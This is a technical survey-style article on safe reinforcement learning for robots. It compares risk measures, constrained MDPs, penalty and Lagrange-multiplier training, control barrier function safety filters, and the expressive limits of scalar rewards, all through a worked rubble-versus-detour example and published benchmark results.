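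Muni and colleagues describe another fix, by Kim and Min (2026), that learns one function for the value of the tail and another for its probability. It works only for runs of fixed length. They also cite Lim and Malik, who showed in 2022 that some methods that learn the whole distribution of returns and use it to choose risk-averse actions produce policies that are optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. A robot's developers can therefore write "CVaR at 0.1" in a specification and train a policy that minimises neither version.

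## Safety constraints, from average limits to absolute ones

A risk measure combines all outcomes into one number, so a shorter crossing can make up for a higher chance of a fall. A safety constraint limits falls or collisions separately from reward, and the robot maximises its reward only among policies that stay within the limit. The limit may apply to an average over many runs or to every moment of every run. A policy that meets an average limit can easily break one that applies at every moment.

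### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds one or more safety costs to the ordinary learning problem. Like the reward, a safety cost is a number that the robot receives at each step, but it has its own limit. For a safety cost C with limit d, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

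maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …]

Here J(π) is the mean return of policy π. If there are several safety costs, the policy must keep each one within its limit. For a finite problem with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy.

In the rubble example, let the safety cost be 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise, and let a fall end the run. Without discounting, J_C is then the probability of a fall, which is 2% for the rubble and zero for the detour. A limit of 5% allows both routes, so the robot takes the rubble, which has the lower mean cost (13.8 compared with 18). A limit of 1% rules out a policy that always takes the rubble.

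The limit does not rule out the rubble altogether, because a policy in a CMDP can choose its actions at random. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two routes falls in 1% of runs and has a mean cost of 15.9, so it meets the limit and does better than one that always takes the detour. But whenever it crosses the rubble, its chance of falling is still 2%. A designer who objects to this has to exclude random policies as well.

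Discounting can also weaken the limit. If γ is 0.99 and falls happen at step 100, each one counts as only 0.37 of a fall. The rubble's J_C is then 0.73%, so a 1% limit lets the robot cross the rubble every time. The limit corresponds to a probability of falling only if the safety cost is undiscounted.

### Seven forms of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common forms of constraint, including the CMDP's limit on expected total cost. The table lists them in the survey's order and omits discounting. The safety cost at step t is cₜ, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the limit. The last column applies each form to a policy that always takes the rubble route, where a fall has a safety cost of 1 and ends the run.

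| What the constraint limits | Condition | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ ξ | Allows the rubble at ξ = 5%, forbids it at 1% |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[number of steps in an unsafe state] ≤ ξ | The same |
| Probability of ever being unsafe (joint chance constraint) | P(unsafe at some step) ≤ ξ | The same |
| Expected cost per step | E[cₜ] ≤ ξₜ at every t | Depends on where on the route the falls happen |
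| Total cost, with certainty | P(Σ cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 | Forbids the rubble for any ξ below 1 |
| Cost per step, with certainty, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 at every t | Forbids the rubble for any ξ below 1 |
| Cost per step, with certainty, changing limit | P(cₜ ≤ ξₜ) = 1 at every t | Forbids the rubble if ξₜ is below 1 wherever a fall is possible |

The first three forms agree here only because a fall ends the run. Suppose the robot lies where it fell for 30 steps before the run ends. The probability of ever being in an unsafe state is still 2%, but the expected number of steps in one is 0.6. With a limit of 0.05, the rubble is allowed under the joint chance constraint but forbidden under the limit on expected visits. The joint chance constraint limits the same quantity that Geibel and Wysotzki call risk. According to Wachi and colleagues, problems with this constraint are hard to solve directly,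 and most researchers rely on approximations or extra assumptions.

Whether a route meets a limit on the expected cost per step depends on how the danger is spread along it. If the rubble has twenty slabs and the 2% risk of falling is spread evenly over them, the robot has about a 0.1% chance of falling at each slab, so a limit of 0.5% per step allows the route. The same limit forbids the route if the whole 2% comes from one loose slab. But it would allow a route with a 0.5% risk at each of the twenty slabs, or about 10% in total, which a limit of 5% on the total would forbid. The survey's order therefore runs roughly from averages to certainty, but it isn't a strict ranking.

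Constraints that must hold with certainty rule out crossing the rubble if there is any chance of a fall, provided the limit is below the cost of a fall. They are more useful for smaller costs that add up. If every stumble costs 0.2 and the total may never exceed 1, the robot can stumble five times in a run but not six, so after the fifth it has to stop if it might stumble again. A fixed limit of 0.2 per step would allow any number of stumbles but no harder impact. Changing limits suit cases such as Wachi and colleagues' example of a speed limit that varies along a road.

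*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also lists a constraint that requires the total cost to stay under its limit with at least a chosen probability. When that probability is one, the limit must hold with certainty. Wachi and colleagues leave several other forms out of their comparison, such as limits on the variance of the return, the requirement that the robot can always get back to a safe starting state, and rules written in formal logic or plain language.

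### Which forms can replace which

Many algorithms handle only one form of constraint, so it helps to know when one form can replace another. Wachi and colleagues say that one problem can be transformed into another if the second can be set up to permit exactly the same policies. Their main tool is the budget that remains at each step. The total cost stays within ξ exactly when each step's cost is no larger than what remains of ξ before that step. For example, after four stumbles the robot has 0.2 left, which is enough for one more.

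This turns an absolute limit on the total into an absolute limit on each step, which changes as the robot uses up its budget. A fixed limit per step is a special case of this, so the last form in the table covers the two above it. Wachi and colleagues apply the same argument to averages and conclude that the expected cost per step covers both the expected total and the expected visits to unsafe states.

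A designer could not write down the changing limits in these results in advance. The limit on the next stumble depends on how many the robot has already had, so the robot must keep track of its budget. For averages, the limits depend on the policy itself, and no fixed list of limits can replace them. Suppose a route has two slabs and the limit on the expected total is 2%. A policy with a 2% risk at the first slab and none at the second meets the limit, and so does a policy with the risks the other way round. A fixed list that allows both policies must allow 2% at each slab, so it also allows a policy with 2% at both, which has a total of 4%.

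A limit on expected visits to unsafe states can replace the joint chance constraint, but the two are not equivalent. The probability of being unsafe at least once is never larger than the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, which is the expected number of visits. A policy that keeps expected visits below ξ therefore keeps the probability below ξ too. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, since it never admits a policy that breaks the original constraint but may reject some that satisfy it. It would reject the rubble in the case where the robot lies still for 30 steps.

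They give no conversion between constraints based on averages and those based on certainty. A designer has to choose between the two groups. They expect constraints based on certainty to bring more safety but usually less reward.

### What "hard" means

Engineers often call constraints hard or soft, but these terms are less precise than they sound. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) defines hard constraints as those that "must not be violated under any condition". In its example of adaptive cruise control, keeping a safe distance from the car in front is a hard constraint, and maintaining the driver's chosen speed is a soft one, which the controller gives up when the two conflict.

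Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety constraint. A hard constraint holds at every step. A probabilistic constraint holds at each step with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint is only encouraged, for instance by a penalty that grows with the violation. They class a limit on expected total cost as soft, and therefore the usual CMDP as well. Real robots often mix levels, with hard limits on the motors and soft ones on where the robot may go.

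A CMDP limit restricts an average, so a single run may exceed it by any amount as long as the average stays within it. Under the 5% limit, a robot that falls in one run out of fifty complies. The limit can still look hard because no amount of reward makes up for exceeding it. Achiam and colleagues write that their method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which a reader could easily take as a promise about every run, although the constraint applies to the expected total. The term CMDP also has a stricter use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues use it for a problem whose constraints apply to every state the robot visits, including during training.

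Brunke and colleagues state their probabilistic constraints separately for each time step, so the risk can add up over a run. If a robot has a 99% chance of staying upright at each of twenty steps, and the steps are independent, it falls in about 18% of runs. A joint chance constraint that limits the chance of a fall to 1% over the whole run is much stricter.

### Training with a price on violations

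A common way to train a policy under a CMDP limit is to charge a price for safety costs and adjust it during training. The price, ν, is a Lagrange multiplier. The robot learns to maximise J(π) − νJ_C(π), and after each update of the policy the training program changes the price:

ν ← max(0, ν + a(J_C(π) − d))

where a is a step size. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit, falls while the policy has room to spare, and never drops below zero.

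In the rubble example with a limit of 1%, suppose a is 2,000, the price ν starts at zero and the robot always finds the best route for the current price. It first takes the rubble, which exceeds the limit by 0.01, so each update raises the price by 20. The rubble's cost including the price is 13.8 + 0.02ν, which exceeds the detour's 18 once ν is above 210. After eleven updates the price is 220 and the robot takes the detour. It is now 0.01 below the limit, so the price drops to 200 and the robot goes back to the rubble. From then on it alternates between the two routes, with an average fall rate of 1%.

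With the multiplier, the policies meet the limit on average over these updates, but half of them exceed it. The robot also crossed the rubble in each of the first eleven rounds of training. With a thousand crossings per round, it would have fallen about 220 times before it first tried the detour.

Achiam and colleagues observed a similar delay in simulation. They rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay in a narrower safe region. With an adjustable penalty for leaving that region, the robot roughly respected the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Its violations then rose sharply before the penalty could adjust. Starting with a high penalty avoids such violations early on, but in tests on a simpler robot, a starting penalty of 1,000 could greatly reduce the return. A fixed penalty was no easier to set. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged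 robot far exceeded the safety limit, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" introduces an algorithm, CPO, that is meant to keep every intermediate policy within the safety limit or close to it. At each update, CPO uses runs of the current policy to estimate how the reward and the safety cost would change under slightly different policies. It then picks the best nearby policy whose estimated safety cost is within the limit. The penalty weight on the safety cost is recalculated at every update. If no nearby policy qualifies, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces the safety cost.

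The estimates are less accurate for policies further from the current one, so Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, averaged over states, and ε is the largest change in expected safety cost, over all states, when the new policy, rather than the old one, chooses a single action. The bound is loose when γ is close to one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, even though the discounted total cannot exceed 100 when the safety cost is at most 1 per step. The bound shows that smaller updates limit the excess, but at ordinary settings it may give little information about the fall rate.

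The experiments are stronger evidence for CPO than the bound is. In all the simulated tasks, CPO kept the safety cost near the limit more consistently than the adjustable penalty did. Achiam and colleagues also created a margin for error by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the safety cost. Later researchers describe the method more cautiously. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) says it bounds the size of the worst violation at each update, and *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that the recovery steps may not always work well in practice. In their table of algorithms, Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO, either during or after training.

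In the same table, methods for limits on total cost usually aim for safety only once training has converged, while most methods for limits that must hold with certainty at every step also guarantee safety during training. The difference matters a great deal when a robot learns on real hardware, but hardly at all in simulation, where 220 falls do no damage. Liu and colleagues consider ordinary CMDP methods unsuitable for learning on hardware because these methods often violate the constraints before they reach a safe policy. To be safe from the first step, a robot needs some prior knowledge, such as a model of its own motion.

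### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and uses this kind of knowledge to change an action only when the action would take the robot out of a set of safe states. It works the same way for trained and untrained policies, so it can also protect the robot during training.

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose the robot moves according to

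ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the action, f describes how the robot would move if u were zero, and g describes the effect of the action. Then h is a control barrier function if in every state the robot has at least one available action that satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −k h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and k is a positive constant. h may fall quickly far from the boundary, but only slowly near it and not at all on it. If the inequality always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−kt), so a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Ames and colleagues prove a more general version, in which any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero can replace kh.

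The filter looks for the action closest to the one that the policy proposed, as in the standard form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the inequality above

This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this general type have run 200 to 1,000 times per second on walking robots and scale-model cars.

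The simplest case is a robot whose speed the controller can set directly. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), an object moves towards a wall at the 1-metre mark and must stay beyond the 3-metre mark. The barrier function is the object's distance from the 3-metre mark, and the object may approach at no more than k times that distance. If k is 1 per second, for example, the limit is 2 metres per second when the object is 2 metres from the mark and 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away, so the object slows down smoothly and never crosses the mark.

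A real robot cannot change its speed instantly. As *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) explains, distance alone then no longer works as a barrier function, because a robot that reaches the boundary at speed will cross it however hard it brakes. The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance. For a robot at distance s from an edge, moving towards it at speed v and able to brake at up to b, this gives

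h = s − v²/(2b)

Ames and colleagues use the same idea to keep a car in its lane. Working out the inequality for this h gives an upper limit on the robot's acceleration:

u ≤ b(kh/v − 1)

Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second and can speed up or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. The table shows the limit at several distances for this speed, with k = 1 per second.

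| Distance to the edge | h | Highest acceleration that satisfies the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |
| 0.5 m | −0.5 m | −2.5 m/s² (more than the brakes can deliver) |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1, the filter leaves it unchanged at 5 metres, holds the speed constant at 3 metres and applies half braking at 2 metres. Because the robot slows down, it would normally not reach the last metre at full speed.

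The guarantee depends on what the engineer supplies to the filter:

- A model of the robot's motion. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop and not 1, so at the 1-metre mark even full braking comes too late.
- A safe set. The filter stops the robot at this edge only because someone included the edge in h. For many hazards in a damaged building, nobody has a formula to include.
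- An estimate of the current state. If the robot is 1 metre from the edge but its sensors report 1.5, the filter permits braking at 1.5 metres per second squared when the robot needs 2.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) relaxes the first requirement by extending the theory to disturbances in the model of motion. The state estimate often receives less attention, and Brunke and colleagues explicitly leave state estimation out of their survey.

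Liu and colleagues use the same kind of knowledge without a filter. They rewrite each constraint k(x) ≤ 0, where k is now a function of the state, as k(x) + μ = 0, where μ is an extra variable that is never negative. The solutions form a surface, and the policy chooses only among movements along this surface, so every action it can pick is safe. The method still requires a model and a formula for each constraint. If disturbances of limited size act on the robot, Liu and colleagues prove only that the violations are limited in size, which is weaker than a hard constraint.

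### When no action satisfies the constraint

In the last row of the braking table, the robot will go over the edge whatever it does. No available action meets the constraint, so the quadratic program has no solution and the problem is infeasible. Requiring certainty can also make a whole task infeasible. If the detour carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, a constraint that forbids falls with certainty would rule out both routes, and the robot could not cross.

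For filters, a common cause is a conflict between the safety condition and the limits of the motors or brakes. Ames and colleagues ran into this with their cruise controller. In simulation, their first version kept the required distance but exceeded the acceleration limits set for comfort. They then built the braking limit into the barrier function, much as stopping distance enters h above. The new controller braked earlier and stayed within both limits. Inside the new safe set, the quadratic program always has a solution, because it can relax its one soft goal, reaching the chosen speed.

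For a robot with many joints, finding a set in which a safe action always exists is much harder. One approach uses a backup policy, such as full braking. A state counts as safe if the backup policy would bring the robot to rest without breaking the constraint. This can be too cautious, because the check covers only what one backup policy can achieve in a limited time. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes a larger safe set for a simulated object with limited acceleration, whose controller always pushes it towards the unsafe side. The filter intervenes shortly after the start with the original method but later with the larger set, and the object still stays safe.

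Engineers can also test for infeasibility in advance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives such tests for robots whose motion and safety conditions are linear. Some identify conflicts that no choice of constants like k can remove, so the engineer has to change the safe set or fit stronger motors.

Even a filter that always finds a safe action can stop the robot from completing its task. If an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal, the policy may keep commanding forward motion while the filter keeps blocking it, so the robot stays still. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as endless loops and unbounded paths. All of these can occur even when the unfiltered controller would reach its goal from any starting point.

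## How constraints, penalties and risk-sensitive objectives differ

An engineer who worries about falls can penalize the robot for each fall, limit how often it falls, or train it to optimize a risk measure of its return instead of the mean. All three methods can make the robot take the detour, but they can lead it to choose different routes when the building, the fall rate or the damage changes.

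### Prices, limits and reweighted outcomes

A penalty sets how much each fall counts relative to the other terms in the cost function. In the rubble example, the robot switches to the detour once the penalty exceeds 410 per fall. However large the penalty, the robot will still accept more falls if doing so reduces the other terms enough.

A constraint limits how often the robot may fall, whereas a penalty subtracts reward for each fall. If the limit is 1%, the robot will give up any amount of reward to reduce its fall rate from 1.01% to 0.99%, but none to reduce it from 0.99% to 0.01%.

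A risk-sensitive objective changes how much each outcome counts but sets no limit on cost. CVaR at α = 0.1 gives the worst tenth of outcomes ten times their usual weight and the rest no weight. The robot then minimises this weighted average cost, even if the lowest value it can reach is still high. The designer still has to assign a cost to a fall, because CVaR only changes the weights.

The table compares three specifications that all lead the robot to take the detour in the original building. The penalty adds 300 to the cost of each fall. The constraint limits the probability of a fall to 1% and leaves the mean cost as the objective. The robot must take the same route every time.

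| Situation | Penalty of 300 per fall | Fall probability at most 1% | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original building | Detour (rubble costs 19.8) | Detour | Detour (rubble costs 48) |
| Detour costs 60 | Rubble | Detour | Rubble |
| Fall rate drops to 0.9% | Rubble (14.4) | Rubble | Detour (27.1) |
| Fall rate drops to 0.9%, but a fall costs 800 | Detour (19.8) | Rubble | Detour (81.1) |

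When the detour's cost becomes high, only the constraint keeps the robot off the rubble. It is also the only method that lets the robot cross when falls become rarer but more damaging, because it counts falls regardless of severity. The objective still includes the damage, but the rubble's mean cost of 17.1 remains below the detour's 18.

### Where they meet

The three approaches partly overlap. A chance constraint amounts to a limit on VaR. CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, so a limit on CVaR guarantees the corresponding chance constraint, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the rescue team wants the cost to exceed 50 in at most a tenth of runs. With a VaR of 10 and a CVaR of 48, the rubble meets both this chance constraint and a CVaR limit of 50. If a fall cost 400, the VaR would still be 10 but the CVaR would be 88, so only the chance constraint would allow the rubble.

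A limit on CVaR is a constraint that uses a risk measure. As α goes to zero, CVaR approaches the worst case, so the constraint becomes a limit on total cost that must hold with certainty. For the rubble, CVaR already equals the worst case of 200 at α = 0.02.

In the original building, CVaR can also give the same result as a penalty. At α = 0.1, the rubble's CVaR equals its mean cost with a penalty of 1,710 per fall, for any fall rate up to 10%. Above 10%, the two values differ. At a fall rate of 50%, the CVaR is 200, the worst possible cost, while the mean with the penalty is 960. The matching penalty also depends on the cost of a fall, and would be 7,110 if a fall cost 800 instead of 200.

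### Why a fixed price cannot replace a limit

A fixed penalty that enforces a limit in one building may not act like the constraint in another. Training with a Lagrange multiplier searches for the penalty at which the robot respects the limit. In the rubble example with a limit of 1%, the robot prefers the detour once the penalty per fall is above 210, so an engineer might fix the penalty at 220 and discard the constraint. But in a second building, where the detour costs 25, the rubble costs only 18.2 including the penalty, so the robot takes it and falls twice as often as the limit allows. In a third building, the fall rate is 0.8% and the detour costs 12. The limit allows the rubble there, whose mean cost is 11.5, but the penalty raises this to 13.3 and the robot takes the detour.

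The right penalty weight depends on the transition probabilities, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and these are usually unknown in reinforcement learning. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, even for an expert.

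Even in a known building, the right penalty may not identify the right policy. At exactly 210 per fall, the rubble, the detour and every random mixture of them have the same mean cost, 18, including the penalty. The best policy within the limit chooses between the two routes by a fair coin toss. Its mean cost without the penalty is 15.9, which is 18 minus the penalty for the permitted falls, 210 × 0.01. The penalty therefore gives the correct value, which is what a zero duality gap means, but training with it does not favor the coin toss over always taking the rubble.

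*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of finding the best multiplier, building it into the reward and solving the result as an ordinary problem. This can fail because an ordinary problem always has a best policy that does not randomise, whereas the only best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. The paper allows an exception for extreme limits, where one objective dominates. In its simulations, a walking robot had to keep its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The paper's algorithm damps these swings by updating both the policy and the multiplier with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The paper proves that the policy itself then converges, not just its average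 over training.

If the robot may not randomise, some constrained solutions are not optimal under any fixed penalty. Suppose the building also has a ledge, where the robot falls in 1% of runs and the mean cost is 16.5. Under a 1% limit, the ledge is the best single route. But it beats the rubble only when the penalty per fall is above 270, and the detour only when the penalty is below 150, so a penalised robot never chooses it. Below 210 the robot takes the rubble and breaks the limit, and above 210 it takes the detour, where the mean cost is 1.5 higher than on the ledge. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, gives the general rule that a fixed penalty can reach only the points on the convex envelope of the curve that plots the objective against the constrained quantity. The ledge lies above the straight line between the rubble and the detour. Randomising between those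 two routes can reach any point on that line, and a coin toss gives the same fall rate as the ledge at a mean cost of 15.9.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which fixed reward weights cannot reliably produce the required behaviour, even when the robot can randomise. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third area between them. It can do this by choosing with equal probability between the two moves available at each step. Suppose each step in the middle area earns 1 and each step in either region earns w. If w is above 1, the robot stays in one region permanently. If w is below 1, it spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the two regions. If w equals 1, all policies earn the same. Giving the two regions different weights only makes one more attractive than the other.

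One method for a robot that must visit certain regions often enough gives each region's requirement a weight, makes the weights part of the robot's state, and keeps adjusting them after training. A region's weight rises while the robot is behind on its visits there and falls while it is ahead, and the policy responds to the current weights. Under standard assumptions, the robot provably meets its requirements in the long run with probability one and earns close to the best possible reward. The guarantee applies only to long-run averages, so it doesn't ensure safety on any particular trip.

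### What a single reward can express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a scalar, Markovian reward can express a given task. A scalar reward is a single number, and a Markovian reward depends on the current state and action but not on the past. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task if the mean return ranks the policies in the same order.

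Their first theorem concerns tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward R₁, …, R_k. Some rule combines the mean returns for these objectives into one ranking of policies. If any single reward reproduces that ranking, then so does a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k

A rule that no fixed set of exchange rates can reproduce therefore has no scalar Markovian reward.

The rubble example shows why no single reward can rank policies as a constraint does. Let p be the share of runs in which the robot takes the rubble. Under a 1% limit, policies improve as p rises from 0 to 0.5, because the mean cost falls. Above 0.5 they get worse, because the robot exceeds the limit by more and more. Under any single reward, the mean return is p times the rubble's return plus (1 − p) times the detour's. This is a straight line in p, so it cannot rise until 0.5 and then fall.

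The exceptions are cases in which the constraint does not help choose between policies. This happens when no policy meets the limit, when safety and reward rank the policies identically, or when every policy meets the limit, as every mixture of the two routes does when the limit is 5%.

Lexicographic goals put one objective strictly ahead of another, for example by minimising falls first and comparing costs only when fall rates are equal. They too are inexpressible if at least two of the objectives are non-trivial and rank policies in ways that are neither identical nor opposite. Suppose there is a second safe detour that costs 19. Under the lexicographic goal, always taking it is better than crossing the rubble in one run in a million and taking the first detour in the rest. With a penalty of a million per fall, however, the policy that sometimes crosses costs about 18.02 on average and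 is preferred. A higher penalty reverses this result, but a policy that crosses even more rarely would again be preferred.

The other main theorem concerns attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the sure 5. Economists usually express this preference by applying a concave function to the total. With a square root, the sure option is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

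A Markovian reward cannot generally include such a function, because it is paid step by step. If the 5 arrives as five rewards of 1, taking the square root of each leaves the total at 5. The right choice also depends on past earnings. A robot that already has 100 would compare √105, about 10.25, with the gamble's average of about 10.27, and should now gamble. The theorem makes this precise for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two rewards rank all possible runs in the same order, their returns G₁ and G₂ satisfy

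G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b > 0.

The designer can rescale or shift the return but cannot apply a nonlinear function to it. This rules out the exponential, quadratic and isoelastic utility functions, which are the standard ways to model risk aversion in economics.

### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems depend on what counts as expressing a task. If the designer only wants one particular stationary, deterministic policy to be optimal, a reward of 0 for that policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action always works. For example, a penalty of 1 for stepping onto the rubble is enough to make the detour optimal. But the designer must already know the right policy, which leaves little to learn. This approach also fails for random policies, since no Markovian reward makes a fair coin toss between the two routes the only optimal policy.

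Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training in robotics rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. That is a good reason to care about more than the best policy, but most engineers do not need a reward that ranks every policy correctly. A reward that misranks only terrible policies could still train a good robot. Skalse and Abate leave open how much performance a robot loses when its designer uses an ordinary reward to approximate a task that such a reward cannot express exactly.

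The theorem about risk also compares all conceivable sequences of states and actions, including those that the environment cannot produce. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a reward can produce any transformation of the return. The rubble example has this shape. A penalty could match CVaR there because the designer can change the loss assigned to the fall from 200 to any other number. But designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward may lead to different behaviour in another environment.

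Both theorems assume a fixed set of states. If the state also includes the robot's total reward so far, the designer can set a new reward at each step equal to the increase in the square root of that total. Without discounting, these new rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so an ordinary reward can express the risk-averse goal. The method that tracks accumulated cost to optimise CVaR uses the same idea. Adding memory within a run does not help with a limit on the average over runs, because the mean return is still a straight line in p.

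CMDPs can express every task that rewards can and some that rewards cannot, according to a 2022 result by Miura that Skalse and Abate cite. Miura defined a task as a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones. But no formalism in common use can express every task. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives and proves that several of them can each express a task that the others cannot.

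Some safety requirements concern what the robot could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer who knows the building can list the states from which the robot cannot return and penalise them. But no single ordinary reward expresses the requirement in every building, unless the requirement is vacuous.

### Meeting an average limit by mixing

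CMDPs can limit an average, but that may not be what the designer wanted. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) argue that the best policy under an average limit may combine rare catastrophes with frequent excess caution. Tossing a coin to choose between the rubble and the detour is such a policy under a limit of 0.01 expected falls per run. The robot takes twice the permitted risk on half its runs and a longer, risk-free route on the others. A better training algorithm would not remove this policy, because it is optimal for the problem as stated.

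Their example has a single state. At each step the robot either stops or collects a reward of 1 and continues. Its total should be as high as possible without exceeding 1. If the limit applies to the average total and there is almost no discounting, the best policy that ignores the past tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to stop. It earns nothing in about half the runs and exceeds the limit in about a quarter. A robot that remembers what it has collected can collect exactly 1 and then stop in every run. But the coin-tossing policy also satisfies the average limit and earns just as much on average, so the constraint has to change as well as the robot's memory.

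How serious the objection is depends on the purpose of the limit. The mixture is the cheapest way to stay within budget for a fleet owner who can afford ten repairs per thousand crossings. But a person standing below the rubble during a crossing is not made any safer by the next robot taking the detour.

### Limiting the overrun

Moghimi and Ávila Pires replace the average cost with the average overrun. If C is the total safety cost of a run and b is the budget, their constraint is

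E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ 0.

A run that stays under budget counts as zero, so it cannot offset a run that goes over. Kadota and colleagues introduced this general type of problem, the utility-constrained Markov decision process, in 2006. Its best policies can depend on the robot's whole history, which makes them hard to learn.

Taken literally, the formula sets a limit on total cost that must never be exceeded, because an overrun is never negative and its mean is zero only if overruns never happen. Like other such limits, it suits costs that build up during a run, such as repeated contact with obstacles, better than a single possible fall.

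The learning algorithm, utility-constrained policies (UCP), adds a running total called the stock to the robot's state. The stock starts at −b and rises with each safety cost, so it becomes positive once the total cost exceeds the limit b. A distributional critic predicts the distribution of future rewards and costs. The algorithm uses this prediction and the stock to compute the expected overrun for each action. The policy learns to maximise expected return minus a multiplier times this overrun.

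UCP starts each training run with a random budget between 0 and 30 and keeps a separate multiplier for each of 31 budget levels in that range, so an operator can choose the budget after training. Each multiplier rises when the observed overrun exceeds a tolerance of one in a million and falls otherwise. Without the tolerance, it could never fall, and an early increase that was too large would make the robot permanently too cautious.

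An earlier method, Sauté RL, also tracks the remaining budget, but once the budget is used up, it replaces the reward at every step with the same large penalty. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that this makes all violations look equally bad. UCP penalizes larger violations more, so the robot can still learn that an overrun of 1 is better than an overrun of 30.

### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared UCP with seven existing methods on 22 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark with a limit of 25 on the average cost per run. In 16 navigation tasks, robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects or move in circles while avoiding areas and objects that add to the cost. In the other six, they move as fast as they can without exceeding a safe speed. Each method had five training runs, with 1,000 test runs for each.

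UCP matched or beat the other methods on the speed tasks and had the highest average return on every navigation task. Moghimi and Ávila Pires claim a large margin on all 16 navigation tasks, but the margins in their table vary widely. On one task that involves pushing an object with a car, UCP scored 11.3 and no other method scored more than 1.0. On one of the circle tasks, UCP scored 43.1 and the best alternative scored 42.3. For the speed tasks, they chose the best of four budgets after training, an option that most of the other methods do not offer.

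Comparing variants of UCP gives better evidence about the constraint itself. The table shows results for a car that must reach goals, with a budget of 25.

| Variant | Return | Mean cost | Runs over budget | Mean cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the overrun, random budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limit on the overrun, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
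| Limit on the average, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on the average, no running total | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

The last variant is an ordinary CMDP method. Its average cost is well within the limit, but nearly three in ten runs exceed the budget, often by a wide margin. UCP reduces this to about one in ten and lowers the return by about 9%. It still falls well short of its formula's requirement that runs stay within the budget with certainty.

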